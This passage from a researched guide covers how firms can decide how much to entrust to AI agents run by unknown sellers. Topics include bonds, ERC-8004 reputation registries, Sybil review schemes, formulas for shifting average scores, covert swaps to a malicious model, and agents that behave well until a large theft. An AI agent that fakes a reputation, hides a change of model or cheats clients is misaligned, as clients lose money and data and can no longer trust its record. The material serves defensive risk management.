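Insurers usually discourage carelessness by making the policyholder pay part of each loss, raising the premium after a claim, and refusing to cover certain conduct. With a $500 deductible, for example, the seller of an agent would pay all of a $300 loss and $500 of a $2,000 one. Insurers can also charge less to policyholders with good safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. These measures are harder to apply to agents because the seller can change the model, its instructions or its tools after the insurer's inspection, so a policy should require the seller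 to notify the insurer of such changes.

Evidence on whether cyber insurance improves security is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may have helped, but the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with. Many researchers doubt that cyber insurance improves security, partly because criminals may expect more money from insured victims.

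Clients can become careless too. A firm that expects a payout may stop testing its backups or reading the agent's work. The Recourse design limits this by allowing an action only if a repair method is available.

### Objections to bonds

Bonds can exclude honest newcomers. The sample contracts for Recourse pair a $1,000 payout cap with a $10,000 bond, which a new seller charging $300 a job may not have. But the bond is ten times the cap so that it can cover several claims at once. A newcomer with one client needs only enough for one claim, and could start with a small job and a $50 cap. Hu and Chen reply that a newcomer could pass an insurer's audit instead of building up a long record or a large deposit. But the insurer would still know little about the newcomer, and might charge a high premium or refuse coverage.

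The seller also loses the return it could earn on the locked money, and will probably raise its prices to cover this. At 8% a year, a $5,000 bond costs the seller $400 a year, which is $4 a job if it does 100 jobs a year but $80 a job if it does five. Sharing a bond between clients lowers the cost but protects them less when failures coincide. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest restaking, which means pledging the same assets to more than one scheme. It has the same weakness, because a loss in one scheme can leave the others short.

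When a bond is forfeited, the loss normally falls on the person or company behind the agent. The bond will not make the model itself more careful halfway through a task, because software has no wealth of its own and may not care about losing money. If the garden firm can sue a solvent seller, a bond mainly saves time and legal fees. It matters more if the seller is anonymous or abroad, because the firm may never find the owner but can still collect the deposit.

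## Checking a counterpart's track record

The smaller a seller's bond, the more the garden firm has to rely on what the seller's agent has done for other clients. Public registries hold these records, but most entries are poor evidence, so the firm has to work out which ones to count.

### Five checks

The firm should ask these questions in order, because a bad answer to one makes the later answers less useful:

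1. Who answers for the agent? The firm needs the name of a person or company it could sue, confirmed somewhere the agent does not control, such as a company register. Without one, it has to rely on escrow or a bond, however good the record looks.
2. How long has the identity been in use? The firm should count from the first job for an outside client, because anyone can register a name and leave it idle for a year.
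3. Is each rating tied to a job that somebody paid for?
4. Do those jobs resemble this one in kind and value? Hundreds of ten-cent postcode look-ups are weak evidence about a $300 job with access to customer data.
5. Has the model or the owner changed since?

Suppose a registered company runs the data-cleaning agent, which has worked for outside clients for a year and has 240 ratings, with an average of 96 out of 100. The last three checks might reduce them like this:

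| Ratings that still count | Number |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 240 |
| Tied to a payment the firm can find | 31 |
| From clients with no visible link to the seller | 18 |
| For data cleaning | 11 |
| For jobs worth $100 or more | 6 |
| Since the last change of model or owner | 4 |

Even if all four jobs went well, the formula for clean runs allows a failure rate of up to 53%. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it. The average of 96 measures only the level.

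### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for recording who an agent is and how it has performed. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh (2026). It defines three registries, each of which is a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a payment address and a file describing its services. The number is a token that the owner can sell or give away.
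- The reputation registry stores clients' feedback. Each record has a numerical value, two optional tags for what it measures, and an optional link to a file of evidence, such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry is for verdicts by independent checkers, who might rerun a job and stake money on their answer.

Independent verdicts would probably help the firm most, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed validation registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026. By then Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base had 173,473 registered identities between them. Few were working agents, since only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

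The ledger records every transfer of an identity, so the firm can see whether the owner has changed. A transfer can be innocent. One account on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses, which looks like a platform giving them to its users. A transfer after a year of good ratings is more worrying, because the new owner may have bought the reputation.

A change of model leaves no such trace. On the standard's discussion page, *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include the language model it runs on. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that somebody could build a good reputation and then secretly substitute a malicious model. They propose tying each identity to a fingerprint of the model, a record of its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key and a signed delegation from a responsible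 person. Comparing the agent's behaviour with its record should catch a crude substitution, but a model that misbehaves on only a few valuable jobs would probably pass. The firm can at least have the seller name the model version in the contract, so that it has a claim if the seller lied.

### What the ratings are worth

In the deployed registry, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. The stricter first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), required the agent to authorise each client's feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement but warned that it would only partly reduce spam. An owner could authorise fake clients of its own and refuse to authorise real ones who seemed likely to complain.

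The measurement study covered all feedback on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with no declared payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

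A typical record contains little information about the jobs an agent has done. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a score of 80 with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." Quicknode (2026) also shows a record in which a reviewer gave 99 for accuracy to an agent that audits stablecoin reserves. The reviewer had read the agent's registration and description and confirmed that it responded, but no audit appears in the record.

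A rating that declares a payment proof is no more reliable than one with no evidence, because the registry does not check the proof. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings in each group. The firm should therefore look up the payment and confirm that the reviewer paid the agent before the date of the rating.

Escrow makes this harder. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited a payment into the shared escrow contract that Virtuals' marketplace uses. The contract later pays the seller at a different address from the one in the identity registry. The seller could prove it controls the payout address by signing a message with that address's key, and the firm could then look up the seller's jobs.

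A payment can be genuine even though the seller funded it, as with the circular x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced. Even if a marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, a seller can fake a hundred $300 jobs for $1,500 in fees. Proof of payment is most useful when the firm also knows who the client was and can ask about the job.

#### Averages that anyone can move

The values in the registry do not share a scale. Some reviewers use 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, even under the same tag, and some enter revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average of whichever records the caller selects, so a single extreme value can move the result anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

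(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

changes the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Ignoring values outside 0 to 100 prevents that attack but not a slower one. An attacker can raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to τ by adding *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one, which is why the costs in the table are so low. Using the median rating instead of the average would force an attacker to supply about half of all ratings, but an attacker could afford that too at these prices.

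The scores are also inconsistent across blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, an agent's score on one did not correlate significantly with its score on the other.

### How the flagging works

Somebody usually has to send a new blockchain address the money for its first gas fee, and the ledger records who did. The researchers traced each reviewer's address to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

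Much of the reviewers' behavior supports the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, a single funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. Nearly three in four of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 made no further transactions.

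The method can still flag innocent people. An exchange or marketplace may send thousands of unrelated users their first coins from one address. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders for a similar reason, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary addresses. They did not measure how many flags were false, so the percentages are best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds.

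It can also miss real groups. A careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different source, and excluding smart contracts hides groups like the 80 wallets on Base. The researchers found that group by tracing the contract's funding transactions back to the operator.

A flag does not show why a rating was posted. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A rival could also buy false reviews to make a seller look dishonest. The firm should ignore flagged ratings, good or bad, but not treat them as proof that the seller cheated.

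### False names and fresh names

Two old problems make such records unreliable. A seller can control many false identities, called Sybil identities, and use them to review itself or to pose as several competing agents. A seller with a bad reputation can also drop its name and register a new one.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed the second problem in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. If the garden firm treats newcomers as well as it treats sellers with good records, a seller that has cheated can return under a new name and lose almost nothing. A bad rating hurts only if a new name is worth less than an established one. In the paper's model, people cooperate because newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement supports much more cooperation if people can change names freely and occasionally make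 honest mistakes. Honest newcomers are also treated worse, which is the social cost in the title.

The firm might require the data-cleaning agent to complete five $20 jobs before offering it one for $300. A seller that cheats and returns under a new name would have to do the small jobs again. Gatta and colleagues similarly argue that winning back clients takes time, even if registering a new identity is nearly free. Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on how much the firm entrusts to the seller.

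Requiring new sellers to start with small jobs is less effective if they can buy and sell identities. A cheat could buy an ERC-8004 identity whose previous owner had already done the small jobs, or build track records for several identities at once and keep the extras in reserve.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the model, covers two alternatives. Charging for identities lets clients trust newcomers sooner, because replacing a name costs money, but it excludes honest sellers who cannot afford the fee. Identifier commitments avoid the fee by giving each participant one pseudonym that cannot be replaced, but somebody has to make sure that nobody obtains a second pseudonym.

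### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a system meant to make false identities useless instead of detecting them. The system represents trust as a network of one-way links between agents, each with a capacity measured in money. A payment can go ahead only if one or more routes from payer to payee together have enough free capacity to cover it.

In one example, an attacker controls an agent with four false identities behind it. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents into this group. The attacker can create links with a capacity of 1,000 between its own identities, but every route from an honest agent into the group still crosses one of the first two links. Honest agents can therefore have at most 20 at risk in the group at any moment, whether it contains four false identities or 10,000.

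Suppose the amounts are in dollars, the garden firm has one of the two links and an honest plant nursery has the other. The firm wants to pay $15 to one of the false identities. It can use $10 of its own link and $5 of the nursery's, provided that it trusts the nursery for at least $5. The $15 goes straight from the firm to the payee, and the nursery pays nothing. A smart contract makes the payment and reserves the capacity in one step, so no other payment can rely on the same $15 of trust. The firm's rating then decides what happens to the reserved capacity:

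| | Free capacity into the group | Reserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| After the payment | $5 | $15 | $20 |
| After a good rating | $35 | $0 | $35 |
| After a neutral rating, or none by the deadline | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| After a bad rating | $5 | $0 | $5 |

A good rating releases the $15 and adds a new $15 link from the firm to the payee. A neutral rating only releases the $15. A bad rating permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link along the route, so the firm's link to the nursery also shrinks by $5.

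New sellers have no links leading to them. They can buy their first capacity from a TrustRoot, one of a few agents assumed to be honest, for a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. This is an entry fee of the kind Friedman and Resnick anticipated. A seller gains nothing by splitting itself into a thousand identities, because giving each one $1 of capacity still costs $1,000 in total.

#### Tests and costs

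Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 owners of registered agents, joined by 1,628 links based on Ethereum transfers between them. They tested five parts of the network in turn, treating each as controlled by an attacker and adding up to 10,000 false identities to it. The money at risk stayed within the capacity of the links leading into that part. Under two simpler policies, which set limits by counting good reviews or adding up reported sales, 10,000 identities raised the money at risk 10,000-fold. Those policies had no defence against false reviews, so they were easy to outperform. The bound on losses is proved mathematically, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies it correctly.

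Approving a payment over a single direct link would cost between 4 and 21 cents at the assumed Ethereum prices, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. A route of eight links would cost 11 to 56 cents, and the rating afterwards would add a few cents. These fees are reasonable for a $300 job but not for most x402 payments, which are under ten cents.

The larger practical problem is that the system would refuse many legitimate payments. In a test of 100 payments of up to about $12 each, all between owners who were already connected, it approved 50 even with generous limits on the number and length of routes. Of the 50 it refused, 44 failed because the links between the owners had too little capacity. Fewer than 2% of all possible pairs of owners had any connection. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the system approved every payment under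 the same limits, so it might work much better in a mature market.

#### What the bound leaves out

The $20 limit applies at any one moment and does not cap total losses. A seller can raise the limit by doing good work, since each good rating adds the job's value to the client's link. If the firm starts with a $10 link and pays the seller $990 for jobs it rates well, the seller's next job could put $1,000 at risk.

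The system also depends on clients noticing failures. If the firm does not find the errors in its address list before the rating deadline, the system treats the job as neutral and restores the capacity, so the seller can do the same again. A later deadline gives the firm more time to check but keeps honest agents' capacity tied up longer.

Malicious buyers can damage the network too, by hiring honest sellers through other honest agents and giving them bad ratings. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes can have at most six links, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy no more than $500 of trust between honest agents. But the attack may cost less than $100, because the sellers might refund some of the money and their work may be worth something to the attacker. Even without giving bad ratings, a buyer can keep others from using capacity by repeatedly reserving it and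 letting the deadline pass.

A link's capacity measures only payments, so a seller that secretly copies the customer list can still earn a good rating and a higher limit.

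## Choosing how much to entrust to a counterpart agent

The garden firm can now estimate what a failure would cost it and how little the seller's record proves. It still has to decide how much money to entrust to the seller. Economists study this choice with a short experiment called the trust game.

### The trust game

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) paired strangers and gave each person $10. The first player could send any part of their money to the second. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player then chose how much to return. The players were anonymous and met only once, so no reputation, contract or penalty pushed the second player to return anything. A second player who cared only about money would return nothing, and a first player who expected that would send nothing.

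Of the 32 first players, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent, on average. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or less, but another 12 returned more than their partners had sent. When Berg and colleagues showed these results to a new group before it played, first players sent only 20 cents more on average but made an average profit of $1.10. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf 2006) quotes a survey of such experiments, which found that trust earns a return of around zero.

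Average returns cannot by themselves justify a limit between nothing and everything. Suppose a job gains the firm *g* for each dollar it entrusts if all goes well, and loses it a share *l* of the money if the job fails, which happens with probability *p*. If the firm entrusts *x* dollars, its expected gain is

*x* × [(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*].

The part in brackets does not depend on *x*. If it is positive, every extra dollar adds to the expected gain and the firm should entrust all it has. If it is negative, the firm should entrust nothing.

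The firm has a reason to entrust an intermediate amount if a large loss would hurt it disproportionately, or if a larger sum makes failure more likely. The trust game gives weak evidence that larger sums do make failure more likely. Players who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, a profit of $2.17, but those who sent $10 made an average of only 20 cents. These groups had just six and five people. The firm should use the lower of two limits: one for honest mistakes, where the main concern is ruin, and one for cheating, where a larger sum is a greater temptation.

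### A limit for honest mistakes

Suppose each job has a 95% chance of earning 10% on the money entrusted and a 5% chance of losing all of it. If the firm entrusts its whole budget every time, after 50 jobs it will have, on average, about nine times what it started with. But that average comes entirely from the 8% of cases in which no job fails, and in the other 92% the firm has nothing left.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money a gambler should bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. The same calculation applies to entrusted funds. If the firm entrusts a share *f* of its budget, a good job multiplies the budget by 1 + *gf* and a failure multiplies it by 1 − *lf*. Because these results multiply from job to job, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

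(1 − *p*) log(1 + *gf*) + *p* log(1 − *lf*)

This is highest when

*f* = (1 − *p*)/*l* − *p*/*g*.

If the formula gives a negative result, the firm should entrust nothing. If the result is above 100%, the formula allows the firm to entrust the whole budget. The table assumes a gain of 10%.

| Chance of failure | Share of budget if a failure loses everything | Share of budget if a bond or refund returns half |
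|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 100% |
| 8% | 12% | 100% |
| 9% | 1% | 92% |
| 12% | 0% | 56% |
| 16% | 0% | 8% |

The best amount to entrust depends heavily on the chance of failure, which the firm never knows exactly. Suppose it entrusts 45% of its budget because it believes that 5% of jobs fail. If it is right, its budget grows by about 1.2% a job in the long run. If 8% of jobs fail, its budget shrinks by about 0.7% a job. With half the stake, 22.5%, the budget grows by about 0.8% a job if the estimate is right and roughly holds steady if the true rate is 8%. The smaller stake gives up less than a third of the growth and leaves a large margin of error. It also avoids the risk of losing 45% of the budget in one day. At a 5% failure rate, a firm that entrusts 45% each time is more likely than not to suffer such a loss within 14 jobs.

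A cautious firm would also use the upper bound on the failure rate, roughly 3/*n* after *n* jobs without a failure, instead of its best guess. If a success earns 10% and a failure loses the whole stake, the formula then gives a stake of zero until the agent has completed 32 checked jobs without a failure.

The right-hand column also depends on the refund. A firm that entrusts 92% of its budget because it expects half back will lose nearly all of that budget if the bond turns out to be empty.

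The formula assumes that jobs are independent and happen one at a time. If the firm has money with three sellers whose agents all run on one model, it should apply the share to the three sums combined, because one faulty update could cause it to lose all three. Kelly's rule also assumes that lost money is not replaced. If the garden firm's $2,000 budget refills every month and the firm could easily absorb the loss of one month's money, it can take more risk than the formula allows.

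Real jobs also have more than two outcomes, and the worst may cost far more than the sum entrusted. The formula allows a stake only if the chance of failure is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a 10% gain and a total loss, this threshold is 9.1%. If the firm entrusts $200 along with the full customer list, and a failure would also cost $10,000 in notices to customers, the loss is 51 times the stake and the threshold falls to 0.2%. The firm would need about 1,500 jobs without a failure to show that the agent was that reliable, so it is much easier to keep the list out of the job.

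### A limit for deliberate cheating

A dishonest seller compares what it could take now with what it would lose by taking it. Cheating pays if

takings > *q*(*V* + *B*) + *K*.

*q* is the chance that somebody detects and can prove the theft, *V* is the future profit the seller would then lose, *B* is the bond it would forfeit, and *K* is the cost of a new identity, which a careful cheat pays in advance.

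Suppose the seller makes $2 profit on a typical job and has a discount factor of 0.99, so it values a dollar of profit from the next job at 99 cents today, partly because the business might end first. Its future profit is worth 2 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = $198. If it has posted a $100 bond, clients detect 80% of thefts, and a new identity is free, then stealing is profitable when the amount stolen exceeds 0.8 × ($198 + $100), or about $238.

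The seller loses its reputation and its bond only once, however many clients it robs on the same day. All the clients with money at risk therefore share the $238.

| Change from the example | Most that clients can safely entrust in total |
|---|---|
| None | $238 |
| No bond | $158 |
| Clients detect only 40% of thefts | $119 |
| The discount factor is 0.95 | $110 |
| A new name would earn half as much as the old one | $159 |
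| The seller plans to close | $80 |

The firm has to guess most of these numbers, and it should guess low. A seller's future profit is especially easy to overstate. It counts for nothing if the seller could earn as much under a new name. The number of other clients matters just as much. If ten clients have money with the seller at once, each one's share of the $238 is only $24. The seller may be the only one who knows how many clients there are, unless the advances are on a public ledger.

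The takings include everything the seller could gain by cheating, and each kind of theft has its own chance of detection. The firm will soon notice if its look-up money disappears, but it may never learn that the seller kept a copy of a file. If the chance of detecting a copy is 5%, the same seller would find copying worthwhile once the data was worth more than about $15. A larger bond hardly helps, since each extra $100 raises that figure by only $5. The firm can improve its chances of detecting a copy by adding a few invented customers to the file and receiving their mail itself. If an advertisement arrives for one of them, somebody has used the list, and a different invented name for each seller would show where the copy came from.

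### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the condition above, the takings and the seller's future profit are separate numbers. In practice, a good reputation increases both, because clients send more work to a seller they trust and leave more money with it. In Gatta and colleagues' model of this, the seller can either work honestly each period for a fee, a fixed share of the money it handles, or steal a larger share and start again with a poor reputation.

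When reputations change slowly and there is no bond, the result is simple. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

share the seller can steal > fee/(1 − β),

where β is the discount factor and the fee is also a share of the money handled. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee for ever. In their standard example, the seller can steal 70% of the money or earn 6%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stream of fees is worth 120% of the money handled, so a seller with a better reputation has more reason to protect it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth only 60%, and each improvement in reputation adds more to the possible theft than to the value of staying honest.

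Many schemes for agents raise limits as reputation improves. If a seller is impatient and has thin margins, a higher limit could lead to the theft the scheme is meant to prevent. The firm should therefore recalculate the cheating condition before each increase, instead of raising the limit automatically with the seller's score.

A bond can reverse the effect. With the discount factor of 0.9, and if locking up money costs the seller 3% per period, a bond of more than about 14% of the money handled is enough for reputation to discipline sellers again. But in the model, honest sellers put less effort into quality as the required bond grows, because the cost of the locked money makes extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating.

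They also find that cheating is generally worthwhile in more situations for an agent that keeps its name and part of its reputation than for one that has to start again. A plain average lets a cheat keep most of its reputation. If the data-cleaning agent's 240 ratings average 96 and a robbed client adds a zero, the average falls only to 95.6. A firm that sets limits by the average would barely lower the agent's limit after the theft, so it should treat a confirmed theft as a reason to stop, whatever the score.

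The model is purely theoretical. It assumes a seller that calculates its lifetime profit correctly, and Gatta and colleagues did not test it on data from real agent markets.

### Why it helps to start small

The firm doesn't know which kind of seller it has met, and a small first job limits what it can lose while it finds out. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes how firms use trial orders and pilot projects to learn whether a supplier in a developing country can handle a large order. This reasoning is enough when an agent's mistakes are honest.

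Starting small can also deter cheating. Ghosh and Ray (1995), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, study communities in which people can leave a partner and find another who knows nothing of their past. New partners go through a testing phase and cooperate fully only if it succeeds. Some people are too short-sighted ever to cooperate, which gives everyone a reason to test newcomers. This helps deter cheating because anyone who cheats and leaves has to go through the test again.

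Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that honest partners can build a lasting relationship however pessimistic they are about each other at first, though they may have to start with very small stakes.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, work out how small. In their model, a client chooses a stake in each round, and the seller either does the work or takes the money and ends the relationship. Some sellers would gain more from one theft at full stakes than from honest work for ever, and the client cannot tell which. If *h* is the chance that the seller is honest, *L* is the client's loss from a theft at full stakes and *W* is the value to the client of a lasting honest relationship, their equations for very short rounds give an opening stake of

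*h*^(1 + *L*/*W*)

as a share of the full stake. In their worked example, a theft costs the client a tenth of what a lasting relationship is worth. A client that sees a one-in-three chance of honesty opens at 30% of the full stake. If a theft would cost as much as the whole relationship is worth, the same client should open at 11%.

#### Evidence from experiments

People seem to discover the value of starting small on their own. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), pairs of strangers played two rounds of a game in which each could keep some tokens or give the other three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but it could be split between the rounds in any proportion. Pairs earned most when about a third was at stake in the first round and two-thirds in the second. When more than two-thirds was at stake in the second round, too many players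 kept their tokens. Players who could choose the split moved towards the best one, and earned more from it than players whose split a computer had chosen.

Starting small also has a cost, since an honest partner spends the early rounds doing less than it could. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, measured this with 684 students who played a repeated trust game. In one version, the first player could choose low, medium or high trust. In the other, the only choices were high trust and none. The researchers ran both versions under four sets of conditions:

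| Conditions | Share of the possible joint gain, with small steps | Share of the possible joint gain, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 46% |
| A betrayal costs more | 27% | 31% |
| Cooperation earns less | 38% | 38% |
| Cooperation earns less, and three in eight partners always cheat | 13% | 1% |

Small steps clearly helped only in the last case, where cheats were common and there was little to gain from trust. They reduced the joint gain in the standard game, and the middle two differences could easily be due to chance. A firm that deals with a well-known company under an enforceable contract may therefore lose more by starting small than it saves. The garden firm is dealing with a stranger on the open internet, so its situation is much closer to the last case.

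The second players' behaviour also shows that repaying a small amount of trust is weak evidence that someone will repay more. In the first round of the standard game, 59% of the human second players repaid low trust, but only 29% repaid medium trust and 24% repaid high trust. Some who repaid low trust were probably building a reputation to exploit later, as Kartal and colleagues had predicted. The players were students playing for modest sums, and language models may behave differently.

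### How fast to raise the stakes

A cheat compares a theft today with a larger theft tomorrow. Suppose the firm entrusts *S* now and will entrust *S*′ on the next job, and the seller earns a profit of *m* per dollar entrusted if it works honestly. The seller does better by waiting if

*mS* + δ*S*′ > *S*,

where δ is its discount factor. This means that it waits whenever the stake grows by a factor of more than (1 − *m*)/δ, which is the speed limit in Hua and Watson's model. Since *m* cannot be negative for a seller in business, growth faster than 1/δ makes every cheat wait. The table shows what this means for a seller that makes $2 profit a job.

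| Discount factor | Value of future profit | Growth per job above which every cheat waits | Jobs needed to go from $20 to $200 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $198 | 1.0% | 230 |
| 0.95 | $38 | 5.3% | 45 |
| 0.90 | $18 | 11.1% | 22 |

At one job a week, 230 jobs would take more than four years. Few firms will raise their limits that slowly, so gradual increases will not expose a patient cheat. They work better against impatient cheats, which are likely to take $20 today rather than wait a week for $22. But a patient seller also values its future profit more, so the threat of losing that profit works best on the sellers that gradual increases fail to expose.

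The firm also has to keep to its schedule. Hua and Watson give an example in which every cheat steals in the first round, while the stake is still low. Once a seller passes that round, the client is sure it is honest and wants to go straight to the full stake, skipping 28 rounds. But a cheat that foresees this will behave well in the first round and steal in the second, so passing the first round no longer shows that a seller is honest. Watson took up this problem in *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, also from 1999. The garden firm can avoid it by writing the schedule down beforehand and having software enforce it, so that no employee or persuasive seller can skip a stage after a good week.

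### Patient cheats and last jobs

A patient, dishonest seller can complete every small job perfectly and then steal at the top of the schedule. If the schedule has no ceiling, it will eventually reach a sum worth stealing. The firm can protect itself by setting a ceiling below that sum, so that the seller gains nothing by waiting for the last stage.

Early trial jobs also deter cheating less than they seem to if the seller earns its normal profit on them. A cheat that makes $2 on each of five trial jobs earns $10 while building its record. Trial jobs add to the cost of a new identity only if they pay the seller less than it could earn elsewhere.

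The ceiling has to fall when the end of the business is in sight. With a $100 bond and 80% detection, the seller in the earlier example has this much less to lose as its remaining work runs out:

| Jobs left after this one | Value of future profit | Point at which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| No known end | $198 | $238 |
| 100 | $126 | $180 |
| 50 | $78 | $143 |
| 10 | $19 | $95 |
| 0 | $0 | $80 |

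Without a bond, the last figure would be zero, because a careful client would expect the seller to take any sum entrusted to it on the last job. The seller would then have no later profit to lose by taking the money on the job before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first job. Kartal and colleagues point out that this is why, in theory, a relationship with a known end generally cannot build up gradually. Each round leaves less future business to lose, while the stakes are supposed to rise.

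People do not follow this logic all the way back. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, cite an experiment by Cochard and colleagues in which trust and repayment both grew over repeated rounds, then trust fell suddenly near the end. In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, players cooperated even though they knew the second round was the last. The researchers attributed this to people who prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return. A firm cannot assume that a seller's software, or the person who profits from it, has that preference.

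The firm can avoid announcing which job is the last, but a seller can often guess when a 5,000-row list is nearly finished. The firm is safer if it keeps the bond locked until the claims period for the last job has passed, and entrusts less as the end approaches. A job can also be the seller's last without the firm knowing, for instance because the seller's owner has decided to close the business next week, and then only collateral protects the firm.

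### The garden firm's decision

The seller asked for a $300 fee, a $200 advance for address look-ups, and read access to the whole customer database. The firm instead offers to divide the 5,000 records into ten batches of 500, with addresses but no names or order histories. For each batch, it would put a $30 fee in escrow and advance $20 for look-ups. The seller would post a $100 bond, which also covers its other clients.

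The firm first works out the limit for honest mistakes. It expects a clean batch to save $80 in returned parcels, which leaves a gain of $30 after the $50 cost, or 150% of the $20 entrusted. If the batch fails, the escrow returns the fee and the firm loses the $20. The seller's record contains only four relevant jobs, so its failure rate could be as high as 53%. Even at that rate, Kelly's formula gives a limit of about 12% of the $2,000 budget, or $240, because the possible gain is large. The firm halves this to $120.

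For cheating, the firm uses the $238 total from the earlier example. The seller names four other clients that also advance it money, so the garden firm's share is about $48. This is lower than $120, so it becomes the ceiling, and the original request for $200 was more than four times that amount.

| Stage | Work | Most money entrusted at once | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 59 damaged records whose correct addresses the firm knows | $0, because the purchasing agent buys the look-ups | The agent repairs all 59 |
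| Opening | Batches 1 to 3, one at a time | $20 | Every batch passes its test and the receipts match |
| Full | Batches 4 to 9, two at a time | $40 | Every batch passes its test and the receipts match |
| Last | Batch 10 | $0, because the purchasing agent buys the look-ups | |

The firm hides some records with known addresses in every batch, so that the later tests are as hard to fake as the trial. Raising the amount entrusted from $20 to $40 this quickly won't expose a patient cheat, but $40 is below the ceiling, so a cheat should not profit by waiting for it. On the last batch, the seller has no further work from this client to lose. If the seller also thought that other clients would never hear of a theft, only the bond would deter it, and the firm's share of that protection is $16. A batch needs $20, so the firm buys the last look-ups itself.

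The schedule protects the firm's money better than its data. When the seller accounts for $20, the firm can safely entrust another $20, but the seller can keep copies of every address it receives. By the end, it could hold all 5,000 addresses, even though it never received more than 1,000 at once. The firm should start only if it could tolerate a leak of that size. Otherwise, it should send only the records that fail a postcode check, or have its own agent do the work.

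The firm also decides beforehand what would make it cut the limit:

| Event | New ceiling | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clients have money at risk instead of five | $24 | Goes back to one batch at a time |
| The bond expires | $32 | Goes back to one batch at a time |
| The seller announces that it will close | $16 | Advances no more money |
| The model or the owner changes | Unknown | Repeats the trial |
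| A batch fails its test | Unchanged | Rejects the batch, repeats the trial and restarts at $20 |
| A receipt is missing | $0 until the seller explains it | Sends no new batch |
| A receipt is false | $0 | Ends the contract and claims on the bond |

As with any cap, the payment software should enforce these ceilings, not the purchasing agent.

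## Testing whether an agent's trust is well calibrated

The garden firm's ceilings limit what its purchasing agent can entrust to the data-cleaning agent. Below those ceilings, the purchasing agent may still choose whom to hire, when to pay for a check and when to withdraw. Its trust is well calibrated if these choices match what the evidence and stakes justify.

### The cost of a wrong decision

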